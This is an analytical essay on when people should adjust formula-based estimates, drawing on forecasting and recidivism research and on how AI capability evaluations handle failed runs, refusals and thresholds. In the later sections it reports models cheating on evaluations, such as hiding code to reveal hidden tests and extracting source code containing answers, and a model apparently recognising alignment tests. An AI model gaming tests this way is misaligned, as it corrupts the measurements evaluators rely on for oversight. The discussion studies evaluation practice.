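Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is a weakness. Suppose an attack has two steps, each of which succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the half of companies with poor defences and 10 per cent of the time at the half with good defences. Over all companies, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying gives 25 per cent for both. But an attacker who has completed the first step is probably inside a poorly defended company, so the second step then has an 82 per cent chance, and the true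 chance of completing both is 41 per cent. For its cyber models, SaferAI asks experts for that second, conditional number, which is the right one to ask for but hard to work out in one's head. AI abilities are linked too, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every link soon becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

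The models also describe a single point in time, while defenders patch their systems and attackers change tactics, sometimes in the middle of an attack. Modellers can represent these changes only by adding more parameters for someone to estimate. As criminals make AI part of their ordinary work, it becomes harder to observe the baseline of attacks without AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect that estimates of uplift may eventually have to come from experiments with recruited participants. A set of scenarios also leaves out every attack that nobody modelled, so its total is closer to a lower bound on the risk, although a regulator needs an upper bound to decide whether a system is safe enough.

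The workshop found no good option for who should make the estimates. Few people know both a field such as virology and the current state of AI, and it is unclear whether superforecasters can judge such technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap, but using them means asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise the exercise and bias their answers. Even if the models did not do this, policymakers may not accept a safety decision based on simulated experts.

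The hardest problem is validation. Actuaries can compare a model of flood damage with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop suggested some partial checks. Modellers can vary an uncertain input, and if the result barely changes, an error in that input matters little. They can also compare several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most. That would be enough to choose a safeguard, but not to decide whether an AI system has crossed a threshold.

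## Experiments and field studies on adjusting a formula's output

People usually make the final decision on an automated estimate, whether it comes from a rubric, a regression or a simulated panel. Evaluators of AI systems have little data on whether this improves the estimates. Psychologists, sales forecasters and probation services have much more, because they have used formulas for decades and can check the results.

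### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what a person will do. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines them by how they combine the evidence. In the clinical method, someone thinks the evidence over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Both methods can use the same evidence, including human ratings. A rubric whose scores go into a formula is therefore a mechanical method, even though people supply the scores.

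Many psychologists of Meehl's time doubted that group statistics applied to individuals. Gordon Allport argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He was right that other facts about the person could change the figure, but a forecaster still has to weigh those facts correctly, and without them 80 per cent is the best estimate.

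According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. The notes also quote a later count, in which informal prediction was more accurate in at most 5 per cent of 136 studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They substantially outperformed clinicians in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

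In more than half of the studies, the formula did not substantially outperform the experts. Its advantage is modest but consistent, and a formula that only matches an expert is still cheaper. Because these studies compare a person with a formula, they do not show what happens when the person sees the formula's answer and can correct it.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case where a person should override the formula. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data used to build it. An evaluator might similarly discover that a filter had blanked out half of a model's answers on the benchmarks used for an estimate.

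People also see broken legs where there are none, and these mistakes can outweigh the benefit of spotting the real ones. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no verdicts in 1,000 cases. In 20 of them there is a broken leg, and the formula is always wrong. In the other 980 it is right 90 per cent of the time, for 882 correct verdicts. Someone who reverses only the 20 raises the total to 902. If the same person also reverses a tenth of the ordinary cases, chosen no better than at random, about 88 correct verdicts become wrong and about 10 wrong ones become correct. The total falls to about 824, which is worse than the formula alone, even though the person spotted every broken leg.

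To match the formula's accuracy, this person could reverse at most about 1 in 39 of the ordinary cases. More generally, overriding yes-or-no verdicts improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies forecast demand for each product they stock, usually with simple software, and planners then adjust the forecasts they think are wrong. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

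*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes the four companies and how they adjusted their forecasts. Three were manufacturers of medicines, food and household products, which forecast monthly and adjusted between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and adjusted far fewer. Staff from marketing, sales, production and logistics usually agreed the changes in a meeting. In the table below, "smaller" and "larger" adjustments are those below and above the median size. An adjustment has the right direction if actual sales were on the same side of the software's forecast as the adjusted forecast.

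| Adjustments | Median error before | Median error after | Right direction, smaller | Right direction, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's small upward adjustments went in the right direction only 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the mean error from 29.1 to 39.6 per cent, because some overshot badly.

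The error measure exaggerates this contrast between upward and downward adjustments. It divides the error by actual sales, which penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily. For example, forecasting 200 when sales are 100 counts as a 100 per cent error, but forecasting 100 when sales are 200 counts as only 50 per cent. However, upward adjustments are also less often in the right direction, and that result does not depend on the error measure.

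An adjustment reduces a forecast's error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the error. If the software's forecast is 10 units too low, adding anything between 0 and 20 units helps. A small adjustment in the right direction is therefore safer than a large one. But planners make small adjustments when they have weak information, so many small adjustments go in the wrong direction. Planners do seem to know when their information is good, but they misjudge how much it should change the forecast. Fildes and colleagues found that the upward bias in the final forecasts tended to grow with the size of the adjustment.

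Some of the apparent gains also came from correcting poor software forecasts. When the retailer's planners adjusted forecasts downwards, they improved on the software, but their median error was still 20.9 per cent. Simply repeating the latest sales figure for those products would have given 14.7 per cent. Anyone crediting people with improving an automated estimate should first check whether a slightly better formula would have done the same.

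Planners kept making errors despite regular feedback. The researchers considered whether planners who adjusted in the wrong direction had simply expected a change one period too early. If so, their next adjustments should rarely have been wrong. Among the manufacturers, 33 per cent of the adjustments that followed a wrong one were also wrong, about the same as the overall rate of 32 per cent. In a laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), which Fildes and colleagues describe, forecasters kept adjusting even though a display showed them that this was reducing their accuracy and costing them money.

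### Overrides of recidivism scales

Probation and parole services score people on scales that predict whether they will reoffend, and officers can often override the resulting risk level. The usual measure of how well such a scale predicts is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

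*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Officers scored each person on 15 risk factors, and the score placed the person in one of four risk levels. Officers overrode the level for 10.6 per cent of people, nearly always raising it. The researchers compared how well the original and adjusted levels predicted rearrest within two years among the people whose level had changed.

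| Reason for the override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy, such as severe mental illness | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The largest fall in accuracy is little evidence about officers' judgement. Under the policy on sex offences, officers moved about 93 per cent of the people concerned to the top level, and a scale that puts nearly everyone at the same level cannot rank them. The discretionary overrides are a better test of judgement, and they reduced accuracy by a smaller but still clear amount. After those overrides, the 175 people at the lowest level were rearrested at a higher rate (9.7 per cent) than the people at the second-lowest level (7.6 per cent).

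Other scales show much the same result. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight scales. Among people whose level had changed, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. In Ontario, *An Examination of the Professional Override* found overrides in 15.4 per cent of cases, 94.1 per cent of them upward, and the adjusted levels generally predicted less accurately. Accuracy also fell in a Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), summarised by Cohen and colleagues, in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, so a general habit of caution does not explain every case. Cohen and colleagues also summarise a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where the fall was too small to be statistically significant.

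These figures don't by themselves show that officers used poor judgment. The studies mostly counted any rearrest, but officers may have raised some people's risk levels to guard against a rare but terrible offence. That can be a sensible precaution even if it makes the scale worse at predicting rearrest.

The override can also change the outcome. If closer supervision prevents crimes, people whom officers moved to a higher level will be rearrested less often, and a correct override will look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15 per cent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both sets of levels describe the same 27,480 people, so the overall rate had to be the same. The comparison therefore cannot rule out an effect of supervision.

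*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers' overrides of an algorithm in Georgia. The algorithm scores each parolee from 1 to 10. Parolees who score 6 or higher get closer supervision, and those who score 9 or higher get the closest, unless an officer overrides the result. The state assigned officers at random, so the researchers could compare similar parolees near these cut-offs whose officers made different decisions. Overrides to stricter supervision reduced rearrests over three years, while overrides to lighter supervision had no significant effect.

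The researchers, one of whom worked for the Georgia agency, suggest that officers notice things the algorithm misses. The result supports the officers' decisions to override the algorithm, but it does not establish that explanation. Closer supervision might have reduced rearrests just as much among parolees chosen at random. Lighter supervision could also have caused a small increase in rearrests that the study could not detect.

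The clearest evidence that overrides can improve prediction concerns the Static-99, a scale for people convicted of sex offences. Hanson and colleagues (2007) found that officers' overrides slightly reduced the scale's accuracy and that officers often disagreed about when to make them. Accuracy increased when officers based their overrides on risk factors from a second, tested scale. Using the second scale this way is close to using a better formula, but the improvement came from people adding evidence that the first scale lacked.

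### Why organisations allow adjustment anyway

Experiments on "algorithm aversion" suggest that if an organisation responded to these results by forbidding adjustments, its staff might stop using the formula. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones, and paid them based on accuracy. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

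In follow-up experiments published in 2018, the same researchers let some participants change the model's forecasts slightly. These participants were much more likely to use the model and forecast more accurately as a result. It made little difference whether they could move a forecast by 2 percentile points or by 10, so people seemed to care more about having some control over the forecast than about how much they had.

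The participants were not specialists and had little at stake, so the effect on professional evaluators could be weaker or stronger. Still, the experiments give a reason to compare an adjustment with what people would do if they couldn't adjust the formula. If they would otherwise ignore it altogether, a small adjustment is worth allowing even if it does slight harm.

### When an adjustment helps

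Simple statistics can show how far an evaluator should move an automated estimate. Suppose a formula and a person each estimate the same quantity, and neither is biased, so their errors average zero. Let σ_f and σ_p be the standard deviations of their errors, and ρ the correlation between those errors. A combined estimate that gives the person a weight of w is

combined = (1 − w) × formula + w × person.

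The variance of its error is

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_f² + w²σ_p² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_fσ_p,

which is smallest when

w* = (σ_f² − ρσ_fσ_p) / (σ_f² + σ_p² − 2ρσ_fσ_p).

Take a formula with a standard deviation of 1 and a person with 1.5. The formula alone has a variance of 1.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Variance at that weight | Variance of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
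| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

If the person's errors are uncorrelated with the formula's, the person is worth consulting even though they are less accurate, and even a simple average improves on the formula alone. If the correlation is 0.5, the best possible combination removes only 4 per cent of the formula's error variance, and a simple average is worse than the formula alone. Once the correlation reaches σ_f/σ_p, here two-thirds, the person has nothing useful to add, so having independent errors matters at least as much as accuracy.

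V(w) is a parabola, so the variance returns to the formula's own level at twice the best weight. With a correlation of 0.5, weights below 0.29 reduce the variance and larger ones increase it. The same rule applies to a single sales forecast, where an adjustment in the right direction helps if it is less than twice the ideal size.

If the formula gives a 40 per cent probability that the model could complete the network intrusion from earlier sections, and a security engineer would say 70 per cent, giving the engineer's estimate a weight of 0.14 moves the result to about 44 per cent. Averaging the two gives 55 per cent, which probably feels like a modest compromise but is more than three times the adjustment that the weight justifies.

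Adding a person's estimates to the formula's helps even less if the person is biased. If the person's estimates have a weight of 0.14, a constant bias of about 1.3 in them adds as much squared error as the combination had removed.

One weight does not suit every case, because evaluators sometimes know of a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula does not account for. If an evaluator knows that a filter has spoiled the benchmark scores, the formula's typical error in this case might be 5 instead of 1. With uncorrelated errors, the best weight on the person's judgment is then 0.92. Evaluators therefore need to give their own judgment a low weight in ordinary disagreements and a very high one in the rare cases where they can identify what the formula left out. Often they can avoid choosing a weight by correcting the input and recalculating, in this case after rerunning the benchmark without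 the filter.

### Anchoring, double counting and motivated adjustment

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. An engineer who sees the 40 per cent first may say 50 when they would otherwise have said 70. Their answer then carries some of the formula's error, which raises the correlation and makes a second opinion less useful. The sales data partly fit this pattern, since planners gave the software's forecast too much weight in seven of the ten groups of adjusted forecasts that Fildes and colleagues analysed. But in an earlier laboratory study by two of the same researchers, people adjusting for sales promotions ignored the statistical forecast.

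Double counting happens when someone adjusts an estimate because of evidence it already includes. Suppose the odds that a model can complete an intrusion are 1 to 6, and its score on a coding benchmark raises them fourfold to 4 to 6, a probability of 40 per cent. If an engineer is impressed by the same score and multiplies the odds by four again, they become 16 to 6, or 73 per cent.

*Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, guidance from MHS, the publisher of a widely used recidivism scale, recommends training against "double dipping", which means overriding a score because of a factor the scale already counts. Officers in the federal study seem to have done this often. Their most common reason for discretionary overrides was substance abuse, which their scale already scores. It appeared in 25.1 per cent of the cases with coded reasons. Criminal history, which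 the scale also scores, appeared in 9.6 per cent.

A motivated adjustment moves the estimate towards the answer that suits the person making it. Sales planners tended to overestimate sales, and Fildes and colleagues cite earlier research in which 92 per cent of forecasters at a multinational company thought that office politics influenced their forecasts. Correctional staff err towards higher risk ratings. According to Correctional Service of Canada's *Reintegration potential ratings*, staff in Canadian prisons overrode the ratings of 31 per cent of newly admitted non-Aboriginal men, and 91 per cent of those changes made successful release look less likely.

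Incentives probably explain much of this difference. Officers may face blame if someone they rated low commits a serious crime, but few people will complain that an officer watched a harmless person too closely. In an AI company, staff who want to release a model have a reason to lower a danger estimate, while those who would be blamed for a disaster have a reason to raise it, and these pressures may not cancel out.

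### Safeguards

Asking people for their own estimates before they see the automated one is the most direct protection against anchoring, and it takes little effort. If seeing the automated figure first raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5, the best possible reduction in variance, according to the formula for w*, falls from 31 to 4 per cent. But hiding the figure does not help if both estimates rest on the same benchmark results, so evaluators also need to give people information that the automated estimate doesn't use, such as transcripts or access to the model.

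Requiring written reasons protects accuracy less than one might expect. The federal system already required a full justification and a supervisor's approval for every discretionary override, and accuracy still fell. The study had no comparison group working without these rules, so accuracy might have fallen further without them. Written reasons did let the researchers see that officers were citing factors already on the scale, and a reviewer could check for this before accepting a change. A form could require a fact that the formula does not contain and reject any answer that names one of its inputs.

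The evidence on limiting the size of adjustments is mixed. The federal data favour a limit, because the policy that moved people up by as many as three levels did far more damage than discretionary overrides, most of which moved people by one. In the sales data, larger adjustments helped more than smaller ones, so a strict limit would have blocked the most useful changes and left only small ones of little use. Both findings are consistent with a rule that evaluators leave the estimate alone when they have only a vague sense that it is off, and make a large change when they can name and verify a decisive fact. If staff will not accept a formula they cannot adjust, allowing only small adjustments, as in the Dietvorst experiments, limits the loss of accuracy.

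Recording an estimate both before and after adjustment makes it possible to check whether adjustments help, though it does not improve any single estimate. Every before-and-after comparison in this section depended on someone having stored the formula's original output. Precautions should also be recorded separately from estimates. If a developer estimates a 40 per cent chance that a model is over a threshold but treats it as over to be safe, the estimate should stay at 40 per cent and the precaution should be recorded as a decision. Otherwise, anyone who later checks the estimates will count the precaution as a forecasting error. Rearrest statistics may similarly make overrides meant to prevent rare, serious crimes look like errors.

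### Transfer to AI evaluation

Evaluators of AI systems will have far fewer cases to learn from. The sales study contained more than 12,000 adjusted forecasts and the federal study 27,480 overrides, while a developer may release only a few major models a year. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the best combination lowers the variance from 1 to 0.96. If the errors follow a bell curve, it would take about 440 checked estimates for this improvement to reach twice its standard error. With uncorrelated errors, the improvement is larger and about 44 estimates would be enough. To calculate the best weight, evaluators would also have to estimate the size and correlation of the errors from the same short record.

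Feedback is also slower for capability estimates than for sales forecasts. Sales planners learned the true figure within weeks and still repeated their mistakes. Someone who estimates that a model could help a novice make a pathogen may wait years for a relevant trial, or never get one.

The prediction target is also different in AI evaluation. A recidivism scale predicts the same kind of event for thousands of fairly similar people, while regressions on benchmark scores often have to extrapolate to models more capable than any in the data, sometimes with new tools or training methods. This makes the formula weaker and broken legs more common, which strengthens the case for human adjustment. If the errors in the earlier example were reversed, with 1.5 for the formula and 1 for the person, the best weight on the person would be 0.86 instead of 0.14. We therefore can't tell from the older literature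 whether the formula or the person should get more weight in AI evaluation. Its evidence on how people misuse adjustments probably carries over better, because planners and parole officers made similar mistakes in very different jobs.

None of these field studies had people revise an estimate from a language model. Sales software and recidivism scales give a number without an argument, while a language model can write a fluent justification for any number it produces. The justification could help an evaluator notice a missing fact, or persuade them to leave a bad estimate alone.

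## How evaluators adjust capability scores in practice

Evaluators of AI systems more often change the results that go into an estimate than the estimate itself, whereas a sales planner changes the forecast directly. Evaluators rerun a test that crashed, remove a success that came from cheating, or allow for how much better a system might do with better tools. The formula then produces a new figure, and someone who sees only that figure cannot tell how much of it depends on judgement.

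| Reason for adjusting | Usual direction | What evaluators do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation (too little effort to draw out the model's full ability) | Up | Improve the prompts and tools, or add a margin | The size of the margin is a guess |
| Refusals | Up | Test a version that does not refuse, or count the refusal as fixable | The model might have failed anyway |
| Expected improvement after the test | Up | Extend the estimate along a trend | The trend may change |
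| Cheating | Down | Count the run as a failure | The model might have managed the task honestly |
| Contamination (answers in the training data) | Down | Drop the task | A high score alone may look like memorisation |
| Broken tasks | Either | Repair the task and rerun it | Evaluators may look for faults only in results they dislike |

### Rules for failed runs

In 2024 METR published guidelines that tried to turn many of these adjustments into rules. They were meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after moderate further work on prompts, tools and training, without doing all of that work first. Evaluators improve the set-up on practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They read the transcript of every run that fell short of the best score and treat each failure according to its cause.

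METR calls a failure "spurious" if the model refused on ethical grounds or a software bug cut off half of its instructions. The evaluators can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. A failure is "real" if the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept, and it counts once the evaluators have made an honest attempt to fix such failures on the practice tasks. Other failures are "tradeoffs". For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it exhausts its budget, but telling it to work faster would make it do worse on other tasks. Evaluators may either fix such a failure during the test or try to fix it beforehand and accept whatever failures remain.

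A bad habit counts as spurious only if an attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. GPT-4 must also be able to learn to recognise the habit, and the habit must recur in the same direction, as when a model keeps assuming that tasks are easier than they are.

Counting refusals as successes assumes that the model could have solved every task it refused. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, solves 40, fails 40 and refuses 20. Its success rate is 40 per cent if refusals count as failures and 60 per cent if they count as successes. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent, which is right only if those tasks were about as hard as the others. Evaluators can avoid this choice by rerunning the refused tasks on a version of the model that does not refuse.

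The guidelines make it much harder to lower a score than to raise one. Evaluators must not use their discretion over reruns and exclusions to reduce the total, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. Evaluators may alter a task that the model passed too easily only if a clear bug made the task differ from its specification, or if people who retry it find it significantly easier than before. They may exclude a task as memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as the model quoting a long part of a known solution verbatim.

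These one-sided rules make sense if the main worry is missing a danger, but they also bias the estimate upwards. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under them and described them as reasoned guesses. It proposed a check in which evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and another team later tries to do so.

### Later procedures

METR still fixes spurious failures on practice tasks, but its reviewers now also look closely at successes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run a model six times on each test task, or about a thousand runs in total. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people then decide how to score them. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

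Advice on elicitation has also become more specific. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the "harness", meaning the tools, memory and control software around a model, to suit the claim being tested. It says evaluators should keep conditions fixed when comparing two models, but use the strongest set-up that a capable user would plausibly build when estimating what one model can do. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (units of text) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, and OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound.

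OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This should reduce the risk of underestimating the models, but it gives OpenAI some influence over how outsiders test them.

Evidence of deliberate underperformance is harder to turn into an adjustment. For example, Apollo, an outside evaluator, reported two findings about GPT-5.5, neither of which gives evaluators a number to add to a score. When the model understood that high scores might block its release, it still answered correctly. However, 52 per cent of the samples in that situation contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples.

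An estimate may also have to cover the months after the test. In a second 2024 document, an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR has evaluators adjust the measured score for further training and elicitation before comparing it with a threshold. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. If time horizons double every four months and the estimate must hold for six, the multiplier is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, which raises the central estimate to 7.6 hours and the top of the interval to 16.5 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, the multiplier would be about 1.8.

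### Cheating and the time horizon

Evaluators say a model cheats when it gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw or breaking the rules instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR counted only the legitimate ones.

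The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how reviewers treated cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
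|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The simpler scoring formula in METR's 2024 protocol shows how the figures can spread so far. It sorts tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below, from level 0 (1 to 4 minutes) to level 6 (64 to 256 hours). Evaluators add up the success rates on all the levels to get a total L, and the time horizon in hours is

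H = 4^L / 60.

Suppose a model solves everything up to level 3. On levels 4, 5 and 6, it succeeds honestly in 50, 10 and 0 per cent of runs and cheats in 30, 60 and 80 per cent. If cheating counts as failure, L is 4.6 and H is about 10 hours. If it counts as success, L is 6.3 and H is about 103 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs gives about 16 hours, but leaves only a fifth of the level 6 runs. METR now fits a curve instead of using this formula, but leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs still removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

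None of the three treatments is right for every run. If the model cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the run as a failure understates its capability. Counting the run as a success can overstate it, because an answer obtained by cheating is no evidence that the model could have solved the task. Where possible, evaluators should close the loophole and rerun the task. They should also record the exploit, since a model that extracts hidden source code has failed a programming task but shown some of the skill needed for the network intrusion discussed earlier.

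METR did not consider any of its three figures from direct testing robust, so it relied on indirect evidence from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from this evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The judgement may well be correct, but a trend is weak evidence that a particular model has not jumped ahead of it.

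### When a developer cannot rule out a threshold

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, developers sometimes treat it as if it has. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stronger set of protections. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

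Neither decision amounted to an estimate that the model was probably over the threshold. What had changed was that the developer no longer had enough evidence to show that it was below. This reverses the usual burden of proof, and it can be reasonable even when a crossing is unlikely. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards and M the harm from wrongly leaving them off, precaution has the lower expected cost when

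p > C / (C + M).

If the harm M is 50 times the cost C, precaution is worthwhile whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. This threshold depends on the ratio of M to C, which developers can seldom estimate well. Safeguards also hinder people outside the company, such as biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses.

METR's 2024 protocol has a version of this principle that leaves less to judgement. If a developer's safety argument requires 95 per cent confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the interval around the model's score includes that threshold, the developer must either test further or treat the model as above the threshold. For example, the interval of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be entirely below an eight-hour threshold but would include a four-hour one.

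A developer who can keep testing a model until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance. If each of ten independent tests had a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a model, there would be a 22 per cent chance that at least one would do so. METR therefore requires a correction for stopping early.

### Comparison with models already available

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, which is a reason for caution in deciding whether to release one. But Meta and the company Reflection AI each argued that their model would add little to what attackers could already download.

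In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compared Code World Model, a relatively small coding model, with three popular open models: Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. Meta tried a range of prompts, used the best-performing ones, and gave each model ten attempts at every hacking challenge.

| Test | Code World Model | The three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench security puzzles solved | 10 of 40 | 7 to 11 |
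| Practice machines fully compromised | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Meta's own exploitation tasks solved | 1 of 12 | 1 to 2 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 31.2% | 33.2% to 48.1% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 12.5% to 25.0% |

Meta judged that the model was generally comparable to the others or weaker, placed it within the "moderate" risk level of its safety framework, and released it. The evidence supports the claim that the model, as tested, was no better than the best of the three. But Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities, because it assumed that the attacker is not an expert in developing language models. Retraining might help some models more than others and so change their ranking. Meta also noticed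 that models sometimes gave general advice about a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, perhaps because of their safety training.

This kind of comparison also spares evaluators from judging the absolute level of capability. Code World Model roughly matched the human expert reference scores of 22 and 31 per cent on the virology and pathogen tests. An evaluator using a fixed capability threshold would have had to work out what expert-level scores imply for a novice attacker, whereas Meta's argument required only that the other models scored higher.

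The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Reflection AI's much larger Beam model with twelve open models. In biology, Beam ranked eighth of thirteen on two broad knowledge tests, tied for third on virology and came first on practical knowledge of human pathogens. It led the pathogen test by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty from having just 100 questions. On two DNA sequence design tasks, it ranked eleventh on average results, but fifth on one of them when only each model's best attempt counted.

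Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. A specialist scored the plans against a rubric of 14 weighted indicators. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total.

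Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was small but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which the data cannot support. Even if all ten people using a model had scored zero, the true share of novices who would score above zero could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure the uplift from either.

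From all this evidence, Reflection AI judged that Beam's added contribution to biological weapons capability was immaterial and rated the risk "Limited", which it defines as no material shift in the balance between attack and defence and no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open models. Given the rankings, it is plausible that Beam is not far ahead of the others. But attackers also need access to a capable model. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computation than many models of its class, so it could make the same ability available to more people.

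These comparisons make sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects little if an equally useful one is already available. But the baseline moves with each release. The highest score on the pathogen test was 48.1 per cent in Meta's comparison, while the lowest in Reflection AI's was 48.3 per cent. Reflection AI used a newer version of the test, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a model that led the first group might have come last in the second. If every developer may release a model slightly better than the current best, many "immaterial" steps can add up to a large increase in what attackers can do. A fixed threshold would limit the total increase, although other developers' models would still be available if only one developer held back.

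### Discretion and fixed rules

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good argument for discretion. Under its standard rule, METR would have reported 11.3 hours without qualification, despite having good reason to distrust the figure. People writing a rule cannot foresee every way a test will break, and a rule that leaves no room for new evidence can produce a precise but misleading answer. The fact that some errors do more harm than others is a weaker argument for discretion, because evaluators can account for it in a rule beforehand, as METR did when it required evaluators to treat uncertain cases as over the threshold.

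However, a developer that wants to release a model may choose the harness, the comparison models and the meaning of "material". METR warned in 2024 that developers who redesign an evaluation after a model crosses a threshold would face intense pressure to get the desired result. Research on overrides in other fields also gives reason for caution, since people who adjusted formulas often made them less accurate.

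Outside evaluators may also be only partly independent. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

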